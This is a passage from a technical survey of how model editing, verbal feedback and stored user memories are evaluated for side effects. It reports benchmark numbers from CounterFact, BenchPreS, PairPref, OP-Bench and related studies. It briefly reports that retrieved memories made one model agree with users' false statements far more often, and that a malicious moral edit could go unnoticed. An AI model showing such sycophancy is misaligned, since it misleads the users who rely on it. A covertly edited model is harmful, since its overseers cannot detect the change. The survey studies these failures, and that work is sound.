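CounterFact's overall score is the harmonic mean of three shares: how often the edit takes hold, how often it survives a paraphrase, and the Neighbourhood Score. A harmonic mean stays low if any one part is low. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, report shares of 7.6%, 10.5% and 89.3% for an unedited Llama 3 model. Their ordinary average is 35.8%, but the harmonic mean is 12.6%. The overall score in *RLVF* is an ordinary average, so a model that never changes gets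 half the maximum score.

The standard locality formula does without a right answer and counts how often the output stays the same:

locality = (1/n) · Σ 1[ f_new(x) = f_old(x) ]

The sum runs over n neighbouring prompts x. The outputs before and after the edit are f_old(x) and f_new(x), and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the answers to nine of ten neighbouring prompts stay the same, locality is 0.9.

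When "output" means the most probable answer, the formula can miss a large change and count a trivial one. The table shows two invented cases. Its last column gives the KL divergence, Σ P_old · log(P_old / P_new), which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Neighbouring prompt | "French", before and after | "English", before and after | Same top answer | KL divergence |
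|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montesquieu's native language | 90%, 40% | 3%, 38% | yes | 0.57 |
| An obscure painter's native language | 51%, 49% | 49%, 51% | no | 0.0008 |

Locality here is 0.5, and the prompt that fails is the one where the change is harmless. If the model samples from these probabilities, a user who asked about Montesquieu would now get something other than "French" six times in ten, up from one in ten.

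### Side effects that neighbourhood prompts missed

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used an editing method called ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts could not reveal this error because they never mention the subject of the edit.

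The researchers therefore built CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. The model first reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English and then must complete the sentence about Montesquieu. The table gives Neighbourhood Scores for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The last column subtracts the unedited model's drop from each edited model's drop.

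| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+, probably because it has just read the word "English", but the scores of ROME and MEMIT drop far more. MEMIT was the best editor on the original test, slightly ahead of constrained fine-tuning, but constrained fine-tuning is the best on CounterFact+. Its edits are less robust to paraphrase, however, so it isn't the better choice overall.

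A similar test of the Python feedback would ask for a Queue class and then ask about the Haitian revolution in the same conversation. A model might apply the feedback only to the code when the questions come in separate conversations, but also apply it to the history answer when one question follows the other. The baseline model would need to be given the same conversation, since an earlier answer can influence a later one even without feedback.

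Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found these failures by manually inspecting test cases, which they admit is slow and does not scale. An automated search has since found topic drift after factual edits, a problem that neighbourhood prompts are not designed to detect.

### Comparing with the old model instead of the right answer

Using a neighbourhood prompt with a stated right answer means assuming that the model knew that answer before the edit. Liu and colleagues checked this on an unedited eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a common editing dataset. An LLM judge found the model's answers consistent with the dataset's on only about 33% of the questions. Even among those, the model reproduced the dataset's exact wording only 0.5% of the time, since it might write "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

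Some tests are more lenient and give credit for each correct token (a word or part of a word). They show the model the correct answer up to that point and check whether its next token matches. But once a model has read "Massachusetts", it is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The model scored 40.6% on this measure for questions where its answer agreed with the dataset and 37.6% where it disagreed, so the measure barely reflects whether the model knows the fact.

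Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the original. They take each model's probabilities for the first token after the question and measure either the KL divergence between them or how many of the k most probable tokens the two models share. To test these measures, they made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT and varied its setting for how strongly to protect unrelated knowledge over a ten-thousandfold range. The results below are for a version of CounterFact.

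| Protection setting | Old answer beats new one | Same most probable first token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% | 0.127 |
| 15,000 (usual value) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 74.3% | 0.539 |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 |

At the usual setting, the conventional score fell by only 1.6 points, although the most probable first token changed on nearly a quarter of the unrelated prompts. On ZsRE, the conventional score moved in the wrong direction, rising from 38.5% to 42.9% with the weakest protection while agreement on the first token fell to 29.4%.

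The conventional score in the table ranks the settings in nearly the right order, but all the differences fit within 2.6 points, which a small test could easily miss. The third column applies the standard locality formula to one token, and it varies almost as much as the versions that compare the top five or ten tokens. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore seems to come from using the old model as the reference, and little from using a finer scale.

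The choice of measure also affects which editing method looks best. When Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on both datasets, the rankings by conventional locality scores barely agreed (average rank correlation 0.10), while the rankings by their own measures agreed much more closely (0.82). A method can still score well on their measures by changing very little. For example, WISE kept the same first token on 97.7% of unrelated CounterFact prompts, but only 18% of its edits succeeded.

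First tokens are a limited sample of a model's behaviour. An answer may start with "It" instead of "The" and still say the same thing, and two answers that begin alike may end differently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses much of what happens in longer answers.

### Editing under ordinary generation

Scores for whether an edit worked at all were also inflated. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again under ordinary conditions. On Llama 2, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

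The new questions were somewhat harder, but they explain little of the gap. On CounterFact itself, average success across three models fell from 96.5% to 55.7% when the researchers changed only the way they tested. They traced the difference to four habits of editing research:

- Testers used the same bare question for the edit and for the test, with no surrounding instructions.
- They used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens in place of its own. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Albert", the test supplies "Wilhelm" anyway and can still give credit for "Conrad".
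- They cut off the answer at the length of the correct one.
- They gave partial credit for each matching token.

Cutting off answers hid some of the worst failures. When Llama 3 could write until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate on bare questions fell from 95.4% to 47.8%, and a fine-tuning method's rate fell from 100% to 20.2%. Some models gave the right name and then repeated it over and over. Another model correctly answered "April 1st" but then said that the day ends at noon on April 2nd.

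Work on memorised text shows how much difference teacher forcing can make. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used teacher forcing to find 6,831 passages that a model seemed to have memorised. When the model generated the passages without teacher forcing, only 634 were close enough to the original, though this second check also required a closer match.

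The experiments on verbal feedback avoid most of these problems, because GPT-4 judges complete answers that the model wrote itself. Yang and colleagues' results on repeated edits are more relevant to these experiments. A single edit had only minor side effects. After 1,000 successive edits, average locality was 21.3%, and the average success rate across the six methods was 9.3%. Without the most successful method, a form of fine-tuning, the average success rate was about 3%. GRACE kept every unrelated answer intact but succeeded on about 2% of its edits. Models edited with MEND, ROME or MEMIT, which all change weights directly, lost nearly all of both the new answers and the old ones. A good result after training on one or two pieces of feedback is therefore weak evidence about a model trained on a year of corrections.

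### Edits to moral judgements

Two benchmarks apply model editing to judgements, which are closer to feedback about conduct than facts are. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tests edits that change the word a model uses to judge an action. For example, after one edit the model should complete "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates" with "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability". The more than 1,200 edits draw on four ethical theories. GPT-4 generated most of them, along with ten neighbourhood prompts for each edit, which describe other actions to which the old judgement should still apply.

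Ripa and Davies first used the standard locality formula on GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, and every method got a perfect score. They then switched to the absolute change in the probability of a word, but the average changes were still tiny, from zero for SERAC to 0.0027 for a method that puts examples in the prompt. This measure can understate the loss of an unlikely word. If a model gives "irresponsibility" a probability of 0.002 after some prompt, that probability could fall to zero and the score would be only 0.002. Ripa and Davies call their locality prompts and method limited.

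Success also varied within the intended scope. ROME's edits nearly always worked on the original sentence, but they worked only 27% of the time when a prompt described the same action in other words. Low collateral change is less impressive when an edit often fails on the prompts it was meant to change.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found much wider effects. They edited a model's response to a single moral scenario, such as whether to exaggerate one's share of a group project, and then tested it on others from a benchmark of 1,001 scenarios drawn from ten datasets. One edit could raise or lower moral accuracy across many other scenarios, depending on whether it pushed the model towards good or bad conduct.

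Llama 3, however, scored within about 1.2 points of its original results on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning after each type of edit. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of few side effects, and warn that a malicious edit would be hard to notice. One of the four results is doubtful, since 99.6% on school mathematics is surprisingly high for a model of eight billion parameters. But the overall pattern is plausible, as there is no reason to expect a change in attitude to dishonesty to affect arithmetic scores.

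The two studies measured different things on different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. The probability of one word can stay almost constant while a model's choices change, and GPT2-XL may store judgements differently from Llama 3. Both studies also have to assume which inputs an edit should affect. Huang and colleagues define a successful edit as one that leaves every input outside the edited set unchanged, so by that definition the broad moral shift is collateral change. But a person who tells a model not to exaggerate its part in a group project would probably want it to be honest in job applications too.

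### Testing feedback about style and conduct

Feedback about style rarely has one right output, so a tester can't keep a list of correct answers as CounterFact does. But the tester can still compare the new model with the old one, as model-editing tests do. For example, they can check whether feedback about Python changed the model's explanation of the Haitian revolution without knowing the best way to explain it.

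Comparing probabilities suits this purpose because the two explanations don't have to match word for word. It also avoids the sampling noise that affects S_out, since the KL divergence is exactly 0 when the model hasn't changed. But the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide in full. Zero divergence is also the wrong target for training, since the stricter constraint in *RLVF* reduced adherence.

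The first token would often reveal bare code, because a code block starts differently from a paragraph, but it would seldom reveal an emoji at the end of a physics answer. A tester could instead compare the two models' probabilities at every position in the old model's whole answer. This is teacher forcing again, but here it measures change and doesn't credit the model with words that the test supplied. The comparison would detect a higher probability of an emoji after each full stop even if neither model wrote one.

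Feedback that forbids something should also be tested on prompts where the forbidden thing is appropriate. Hakimi and colleagues edited models to stop them reproducing memorised passages, then tested other contexts in which the suppressed words were correct. Their main method damaged 19.31% of those contexts, while scores on broad tasks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. A stronger version damaged 53.34%. For the feedback about emails to a manager, the corresponding prompt is a birthday message to a friend, where the old model would have used emojis and the new one still should. Out-of-scope prompts about history and physics would not reveal a loss of emojis, because the old model didn't use any in those answers.

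The hard in-scope examples of Mitchell and colleagues are also useful for testing whether a model follows feedback. Suppose the user has said that Jared is their boss and later asks for "a quick note to Jared about Friday". The request contains neither "boss" nor "email", but the feedback probably applies. A model that only matches words would leave the emojis in, and a test set whose in-scope prompts all say "email to my boss" would not reveal this error.

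## Benchmarks that put preferences in the model's memory

Memory benchmarks put a preference in text that the model reads before it answers, whereas training and editing usually change the model's weights. Each test item combines a stored preference, a request and a gold label for whether the preference should affect the answer. The tester then checks whether the preference did affect the answer. Because this requires no training or access to the weights, researchers can run the same test on the largest commercial models.

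A model that fails such a test has usually identified the preference but misjudged its scope. When Yoon and colleagues asked ten models to list the preferences in a user's memory, all ten listed every one. Stored notes often give little indication of scope. Unlike "No emojis in emails to my boss", a note that the user likes a humorous tone doesn't specify where it applies, so the model has to work that out from the recipient and the task.

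### Style preferences in formal letters

*BenchPreS* has ten invented users, each with a memory of about 152 facts and preferences. Five of these are preferences about how the model should write: a role (such as a comedian), a format (such as a school newsletter), a tone, a marker (such as emojis or bold type), and a nickname. The model must write to one of 39 recipients for a stated purpose, for example to an agent of the US tax authority about a discrepancy. In that letter, the model may use bold type but should not make jokes. Ten users, 39 recipients and five preferences give 1,950 judgements. The gold label is "apply" for about a third of them and "suppress" for the rest.

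Two rates summarize the results:

MR = preferences applied that should have been suppressed / all preferences that should have been suppressed

AAR = preferences applied that should have been applied / all preferences that should have been applied

MR is the misapplication rate, and AAR is the appropriate application rate. The model's selectivity is AAR minus MR. The right half of the table shows results with a two-sentence "selectivity prompt", in which Yoon and colleagues told the model to include only preferences that suit the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms.

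| Model | MR | AAR | Selectivity | MR, selectivity prompt | AAR, selectivity prompt | Selectivity, selectivity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 88.69% | 2.21 | 12.80% | 84.87% | 72.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 87.63% | 26.48 | 40.68% | 84.84% | 44.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 87.93% | 34.94 | 14.04% | 84.75% | 70.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 87.33% | 46.38 | 21.52% | 86.55% | 65.03 |
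| Mistral 7B | 38.49% | 49.77% | 11.28 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Mistral 7B had the lowest MR of the ten models, but only because it ignored half of the preferences that did fit. GPT-5.2 misapplied preferences about as often as Mistral and applied fitting ones far more often. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models raise or lower their use of all preferences together, since a higher AAR goes with a higher MR. That relation holds when the weakest models are included, but among the eight models with an AAR above 80%, MR ranges from 41% to 86% and shows no clear relation to AAR.

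The selectivity prompt cut Gemini's MR by 73.68 points and its AAR by 3.82 points. Gemini went from the least to the most selective of the four models in the table with results for both prompts. The default prompt, which follows a template from ChatGPT, told models that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". Gemini's poor score under that prompt may therefore reflect how literally it followed this instruction more than any inability to distinguish a tax agent from a friend.

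Reasoning before answering did not help by itself. In two model families, the version with reasoning had a higher AAR but also a higher MR. In one reasoning trace, a model makes a checklist of the stored preferences, including the newsletter format, the sarcastic tone and the nickname "Joker", and applies them all. In another, a model considers each preference and rejects sarcasm as inappropriate for an immigration document. With the selectivity prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B had a lower MR and a higher AAR than the version without reasoning. Extra reasoning seems to help a model carry out the task as it interprets it, so misapplication gets worse when the model interprets the task as satisfying every preference.

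Models had the most trouble suppressing preferences for emojis and nicknames, although these are among the easiest to leave out. One model opened a message to a property insurance agent with "It's Rambo here!" Yoon and colleagues suggest that models treat such surface preferences as simple instructions.

Because all 39 situations are formal, a model might score well with a fixed rule that allows bold type and bans jokes, whoever the recipient is. Testing whether a model adapts to the situation requires cases where following the same preference is right in one and wrong in another.

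### Irrelevant and misleading memories

The benchmark paper *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. The preference and the request are both about audio, so a memory system is likely to retrieve the preference, and the assistant may then recommend fast tracks.

Their benchmark, RPEval, has three labels instead of two. "Ignore" means that the preference should have no effect, "Support" that it should inform the answer alongside general suggestions, and "Dominate" that it should determine the answer. A tester can therefore penalize overuse of a preference even when it is in scope. Someone who likes Italian food and asks where to eat in a new city may want one Italian restaurant on the list, but a list of only Italian restaurants would be what Feng and colleagues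 call a filter bubble. Under MR and AAR, that answer would count as a correct application.

When the right label was "Ignore", people chose it 86% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5, 28% for GPT-4.1, 38% for DeepSeek-V3 and 6% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. Labelling several preferences at once was much harder. People labelled every preference in a set correctly in 73% of cases, and no model did so in more than 6%. Feng and colleagues describe an inverse scaling effect, in which more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results support this only weakly, because the smallest of the four models scored lowest.

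Their remedy asks the model to reason about why the user phrased the request as they did. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(intent | memory, request) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) · P(intent | memory)

The preference for strong rhythm makes the user more likely to want fast music in general, which raises the last term. But someone who wanted fast music would be unlikely to ask for something to fall asleep to, so the second-to-last term is close to zero and the preference has little effect on the prediction. Feng and colleagues report that this method raised the accuracy of the predicted intent by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a large commercial assistant.

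*OP-Bench* tests whole memory systems, including the step that searches for relevant notes. Some of its 1,700 questions are unrelated to the user's interests. Another 100, called baiting questions, seem related to the user but aren't about them, much like near-scope prompts. On baiting questions, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references, as expected, since it had nothing to refer to. It scored 59.0 with a simple search over past conversations and 37.4 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarizes information about the user.

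A better search would not solve this problem. The notes that MemU retrieved for baiting questions were about 80% similar to the question on average, so a filter that keeps similar notes would keep these too. More elaborate memory systems tended to over-personalize more, and this did not always come with better recall. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system Mem0 over-personalized more than simple search did and also scored far lower on a separate test of remembering past conversations.

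*OP-Bench* also measures collateral changes besides overgeneralization. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false statements that the user made or implied fell from 81.0 without memory to 38.6 with memories retrieved by simple search, although nobody had stored a preference for agreement. Memory also made answers to different questions more alike, because the same few facts about the user kept appearing in them. The tested models are now old, so the effects may differ in size in current ones.

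*PersistBench* (2026) tests for similar failures. As Lu and colleagues describe it, 200 of its 500 items test whether memories from one area of life leak into answers about another, 200 test whether memories make the model too agreeable, and 100 test whether it can still use a helpful memory. The last group would expose a model that passed the others by never using memory. The items were selected to expose failures, so the failure rates do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The harmful and helpful uses also involve different memories, so a model could pass both kinds of test without having to use a memory in one case and ignore the same memory in another.

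### One preference in two situations

*PairPref* was built to require this. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request fixed and changes only the situation. In one pair, the user needs food that is "genuinely hot" and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is at a noodle place, ordering dinner only for themselves. In the second, the user will share the bowl with a companion who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. The user still has the preference in the second situation, but the gold label is to set it aside.

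Lu and colleagues test each pair in two ways. In the choosing test, the model picks from the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference (hot pot with extra chilies), one departs from it while acknowledging it (a medium hot pot), one departs from it without comment (a mild noodle soup), and one is off topic. In the writing test, the model writes its own answer.

To measure selectivity in the writing test, an LLM judge scores each answer 1 if it uses the preference explicitly, 0.5 if it uses it implicitly and 0 if it doesn't use it. Pair success is stricter because both answers in a pair must be right. When the model chooses from given replies, it must pick the one that follows the preference in the first situation and either of the replies that depart from it in the second. When the model writes its own replies, it must use the preference in the first, show no reliance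 on it in the second, and complete the request suitably in both.

| Model | Selectivity, choosing | Pair success, choosing | Preference used in both answers, writing | Pair success, writing | Pair success, writing, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% | 26.8% |
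| GLM-5.3 | 56.6 | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.5 | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.3 | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% | not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% | not reported |

Seven of the eight models reached a selectivity of 51.3 to 64.9 points when choosing. When writing, all eight fell to between 1.5 and 14.0 points and succeeded on 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 was the best at choosing but the third worst at writing. Even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly in both situations, it used the preference in both written answers 71.8% to 92.2% of the time.

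In one of these failures, the memory records that the user will drink coffee only if it is single-origin and poured by hand. The user is at a market counter and wants a recommendation. Their prepaid wristband has either plenty of credit or only enough for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the pour-over in the first case and the house drip coffee in the second. When it wrote its own answer for the second case, it began "Skip the urn", recommended spending the credit on food, and suggested walking to another shop for coffee. The judge recorded that the answer used the preference but did not suit the situation.

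The scores make the gap between choosing and writing look larger than it is. When five models repeated the choosing test without the memories, they still picked the preference-following reply in 30% to 40% of the situations where it fitted and in under 3% of those where it did not. Their selectivity was 28 to 37 points, more than half of what they scored with the memories. Some of their apparent skill at choosing must therefore come from matching replies to situations, such as a mild dish to a companion who can't take spice.

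The writing test also has a stricter standard for the second answer. A model succeeds if it chooses the medium hot pot for the hiccuping companion, but if it wrote the same recommendation itself, the judge could reasonably call that implicit use of the preference, and the pair would fail. Lu and colleagues warn against comparing the two success rates directly.

They also exclude a pair from the writing results if either answer hedges, for example by recommending one dish for someone eating alone and another for someone with company. This prevents a model from succeeding by covering both possibilities, but a hedged answer may be the most useful one when the situation is ambiguous. Hedged answers and invalid outputs together removed between 6% and 18% of pairs, depending on the model. These exclusions do not explain the low scores, because even if every excluded pair counted as a success, the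 best model would reach only about 29%.

The memories clearly cause most of the misuse in writing. On the same 0-to-100 scale, GPT-6 Astra's use of the preference where it did not fit averaged 67.4 with memories and 11.3 without. Irrelevant notes in the same memory are a less likely cause, because when researchers cut the memory from 16 notes to five in the choosing test, four of five models misused the preference slightly more often.

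### Deciding and writing

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* looks for the step at which a model goes wrong even though it can tell where a preference belongs. It divides the process into knowing whether the preference applies, deciding whether to apply or suppress it, and writing an answer that follows that decision. The experiments use four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters on *BenchPreS* and part of RPEval.

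The models did well when asked only for a label. Gemma 4 31B correctly labelled 99% of the *BenchPreS* preferences that it should suppress. But when it was asked only to write the letter, those preferences showed strongly in the text, scoring 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. The labelling results were better than those of Feng and colleagues, whose models rarely chose "Ignore". The later experiments used newer models, two labels instead of three, and a prompt that spelled out when to suppress, and any of these could explain the difference.

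To test whether the model's internal activations distinguished fitting from unfitting preferences, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations recorded while the model read a preference. A probe trained on the labelling task also separated the two kinds when the model's task was to write. Given a randomly chosen pair, one fitting and one unfitting, the probe ranked them correctly 80% to 100% of the time in the middle and later layers. The activations therefore contained the information, but a probe can't show that the model was using it.

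To separate deciding from writing, they had each model state its labels and then write the answer in the same reply. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, models more often gave wrong labels and followed them than gave right labels and ignored them. The labels were also less accurate than when models only had to label. Ministral 3 8B correctly suppressed 84% of unfitting preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to write the answer.

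The next experiment measured how far the request to write had moved the decision. At the moment when the model chooses a label, its score is

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

For Ministral 3 8B on *BenchPreS*, adding an instruction to write an answer afterwards raised s by 3.03 on average. Adding an instruction to write a fixed phrase raised it by only 0.11, so having a second task does not by itself explain the larger rise. A rise of 3.03 multiplies the odds of "Apply" by about 21, which would raise a 10% probability of applying a preference to about 70%.

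The order of the scores hardly changed. Fitting preferences still tended to score higher than unfitting ones, but more of both now scored above the threshold for "Apply". If the whole scale has shifted, subtracting a constant from the scores should correct the decisions. Doing this for Ministral 3 8B on *BenchPreS* raised the share of unfitting preferences that the model suppressed from 15% to 71%, on a slightly smaller set of items.

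This account explains Gemma's results less well. A general push towards "Apply" should have raised the share of fitting preferences it applied on *BenchPreS*, but that share fell from 88% to 64% when it had to label and write together.

A simpler fix is to get the labels in a separate call and then give them to the model as it writes. The table shows how strongly unwanted preferences appeared in the answers, on the 1-to-10 scale, where lower is better. The RPEval columns cover explicitly stated preferences.

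| Model | BenchPreS: writes only | BenchPreS: labels and writes together | BenchPreS: labels in a separate call | RPEval: writes only | RPEval: labels and writes together | RPEval: labels in a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 | 8.05 | 5.14 | 4.47 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 | 8.21 | 5.04 | 4.97 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 | 8.87 | 5.59 | 4.83 |
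| Gemma 4 31B | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 | 8.30 | 4.89 | 5.23 |

On *BenchPreS*, the separate call nearly removes the problem for the two larger models. On RPEval, it is little better than labelling and writing in one call, and much leakage remains. The title's claim that over-personalization is a decision failure therefore has much stronger support for style in formal letters than for preferences about what to eat or listen to.

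More reasoning did not improve decisions about which preferences to apply either. The open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 8.04 for unwanted preferences on *BenchPreS* with a low reasoning budget and 8.06 with a high one.

Lu and colleagues have a related explanation for the coffee answer. Once a model has taken on the preference as a goal, it may use its reasoning to find ways of satisfying it, such as the walk to another shop. They also suggest that candidate replies help a model by showing it that it can drop the preference. Neither idea has been tested. They built a classifier that judged whether the preference applied in each situation, without writing an answer, and it reached a selectivity of 62.7 points. Giving those judgements to a model as it writes would show whether making this decision separately helps on *PairPref*, but they do not report that experiment.

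### Why prompting helps more on one benchmark than on the other

A two-sentence instruction nearly solved the problem for Gemini 3 Pro on *BenchPreS*. On *PairPref*, a stricter prompt that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies raised GPT-6 Astra's pair success in writing from 17.9% to 26.8%, but made Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly worse. In the choosing test, it lowered misuse for all eight models and appropriate use for seven. Claude Opus 5's selectivity fell from 64.9 points to 64.0.

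The stricter scoring of pairs is not the main reason. If Gemini's successes at applying and suppressing preferences on *BenchPreS* were independent, it would get both a fitting and an unfitting preference right in about 12% of cases with the default prompt (0.887 × 0.135) and about 74% with the selectivity prompt (0.849 × 0.872). The 12% is similar to the writing results on *PairPref*, but the 74% is far above what any prompt achieved there.

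The starting prompts explain some of the difference. The default prompt on *BenchPreS* pushed models towards using memories, while the one on *PairPref* already included an instruction to use them only when relevant, so a correction had less room to improve the results. But when Lu and colleagues removed the words about relevance, misuse in the choosing test rose by less than three points for every model, so this wording may matter little on their items. They don't report the same check for written answers.

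The kind of preference is a more promising explanation. All the preferences in *BenchPreS* concern style, and a model can leave out the jokes and still write the same letter to the tax agent. Those in *PairPref* concern content, so a model that ignores one has to come up with a different answer. A user who asks what to order needs some recommendation, and the stored preference is the most specific information the model has about what that person likes. The separate-call results also support this explanation, since the same four models improved much more on style preferences than on the everyday preferences in RPEval. But those models also labelled the RPEval preferences less accurately, so worse decisions may explain part of that difference.

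The benchmarks' situations also differ. Prompting a model to respect the norms of the task nearly gives it the answer when the task is a letter to a court clerk. The same prompt helps much less when a wristband is short of credit and the model must infer that the user can't afford the pour-over. Separating the two explanations would require testing style preferences in situations that call for inference, and content preferences in situations where an obvious norm rules them out. No model appears in both benchmarks' main results, so running one set of models on both would be an easy first step.

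### Whether users would agree with the gold labels

Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well agree with "Skip the urn". The stored note includes the word "only", and some people would rather go without coffee than drink it from an urn. On this view, Claude Opus 5's answer fits the user better than the gold label does. Lu and colleagues had two people check 200 pairs, some of which had been revised. In 165 pairs, both people rejected the preference-following reply in the second situation, and in the other 35, at least one did not.

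The objection is weaker for *BenchPreS* because a court clerk or a loan officer reads the letter. Few users would probably want "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" at the top of their loan application.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some evidence on what people want. Its 87 participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with their memories and one without. The table shows which answers they chose under three instructions about how freely to use memory.

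| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People liked answers with memory least when the model used memory most freely, so benchmark designers have some reason to penalize overuse. Preferences also differed between models under the middle instruction, with participants preferring the answer without memory in 59.5% of comparisons for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.5% for Claude Opus 5. The study used only the queries where memory changed the answer most, so these figures don't show how often memory helps in everyday use.

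They also don't show that users agree with particular gold labels. One participant asked when to work on a presentation, and the memory stored about them recorded that they were most productive around noon. Most labellers would presumably call that memory relevant, but the participant much preferred the answer without it. That answer was also longer and more detailed, and across the study, length and the number of headings predicted people's choices better than any measure of how well the answer used memory.

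GPT-5.2, used as an automatic judge, preferred the answer with memory in 67.2% of the clearest comparisons, while participants preferred it in 45.0%. A benchmark that used such a judge to pick the better answer would reward overuse of memory. *BenchPreS* avoids this because its judge only checks whether the text follows a given preference.

Much of the dispute over labels would disappear if the user stated the scope of the feedback, as in "no emojis in emails to my boss". The examples from *BenchPreS* and *PairPref* don't state a scope, so models may fail less often on feedback that does than on these benchmarks. Testing this would require comparing each answer with one written without the memory. A judge that sees only the answer and the preference would count any explanation of gravity without emojis as following the feedback, even if the model would have left them out anyway.

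## Open-ended searches for changes nobody asked for

A fixed test can only find changes its designers thought to look for. If feedback about emojis also made a model more likely to agree with false claims, S_out and locality scores could both stay the same.

In an open-ended search, the tester gives the same prompts to the model before and after a change. Another language model reads both sets of answers and proposes a difference, which the tester then checks on new prompts. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated this procedure and added a statistical test for each proposed difference.

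### From paired answers to tested differences

The search needs a large bank of prompts, and Pope and colleagues used three such banks. Persona has 135 categories of statements about character and values, and each prompt is a question about whether the model would say a given statement. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. BOLD has 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia for the model to complete. The researchers kept Persona's categories and sorted similar prompts from the other two banks into groups, 15 for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD, so that each comparison stays within one subject.

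For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model and writes a hypothesis of at most 100 words about how the models' answers differ. The judge, a cheaper model called Qwen3-Next-80B, then receives the hypothesis and one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 did not see, with no indication of which model wrote it. The judge rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.

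After 120 to 400 ratings per hypothesis, the researchers calculate the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer from the changed one. A judge that guessed would score 0.5, and one that always told the models apart would score 1.

With many hypotheses, some will pass by luck. If all 135 Persona hypotheses were worthless, about seven would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the M hypotheses by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the judge were guessing, and finds the largest i for which

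p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / M) · 0.05

The procedure accepts that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. If it accepts 41 of 135, the largest p-value among them must be about 0.015 or less. It limits the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false to 5%, or about two of the 41.

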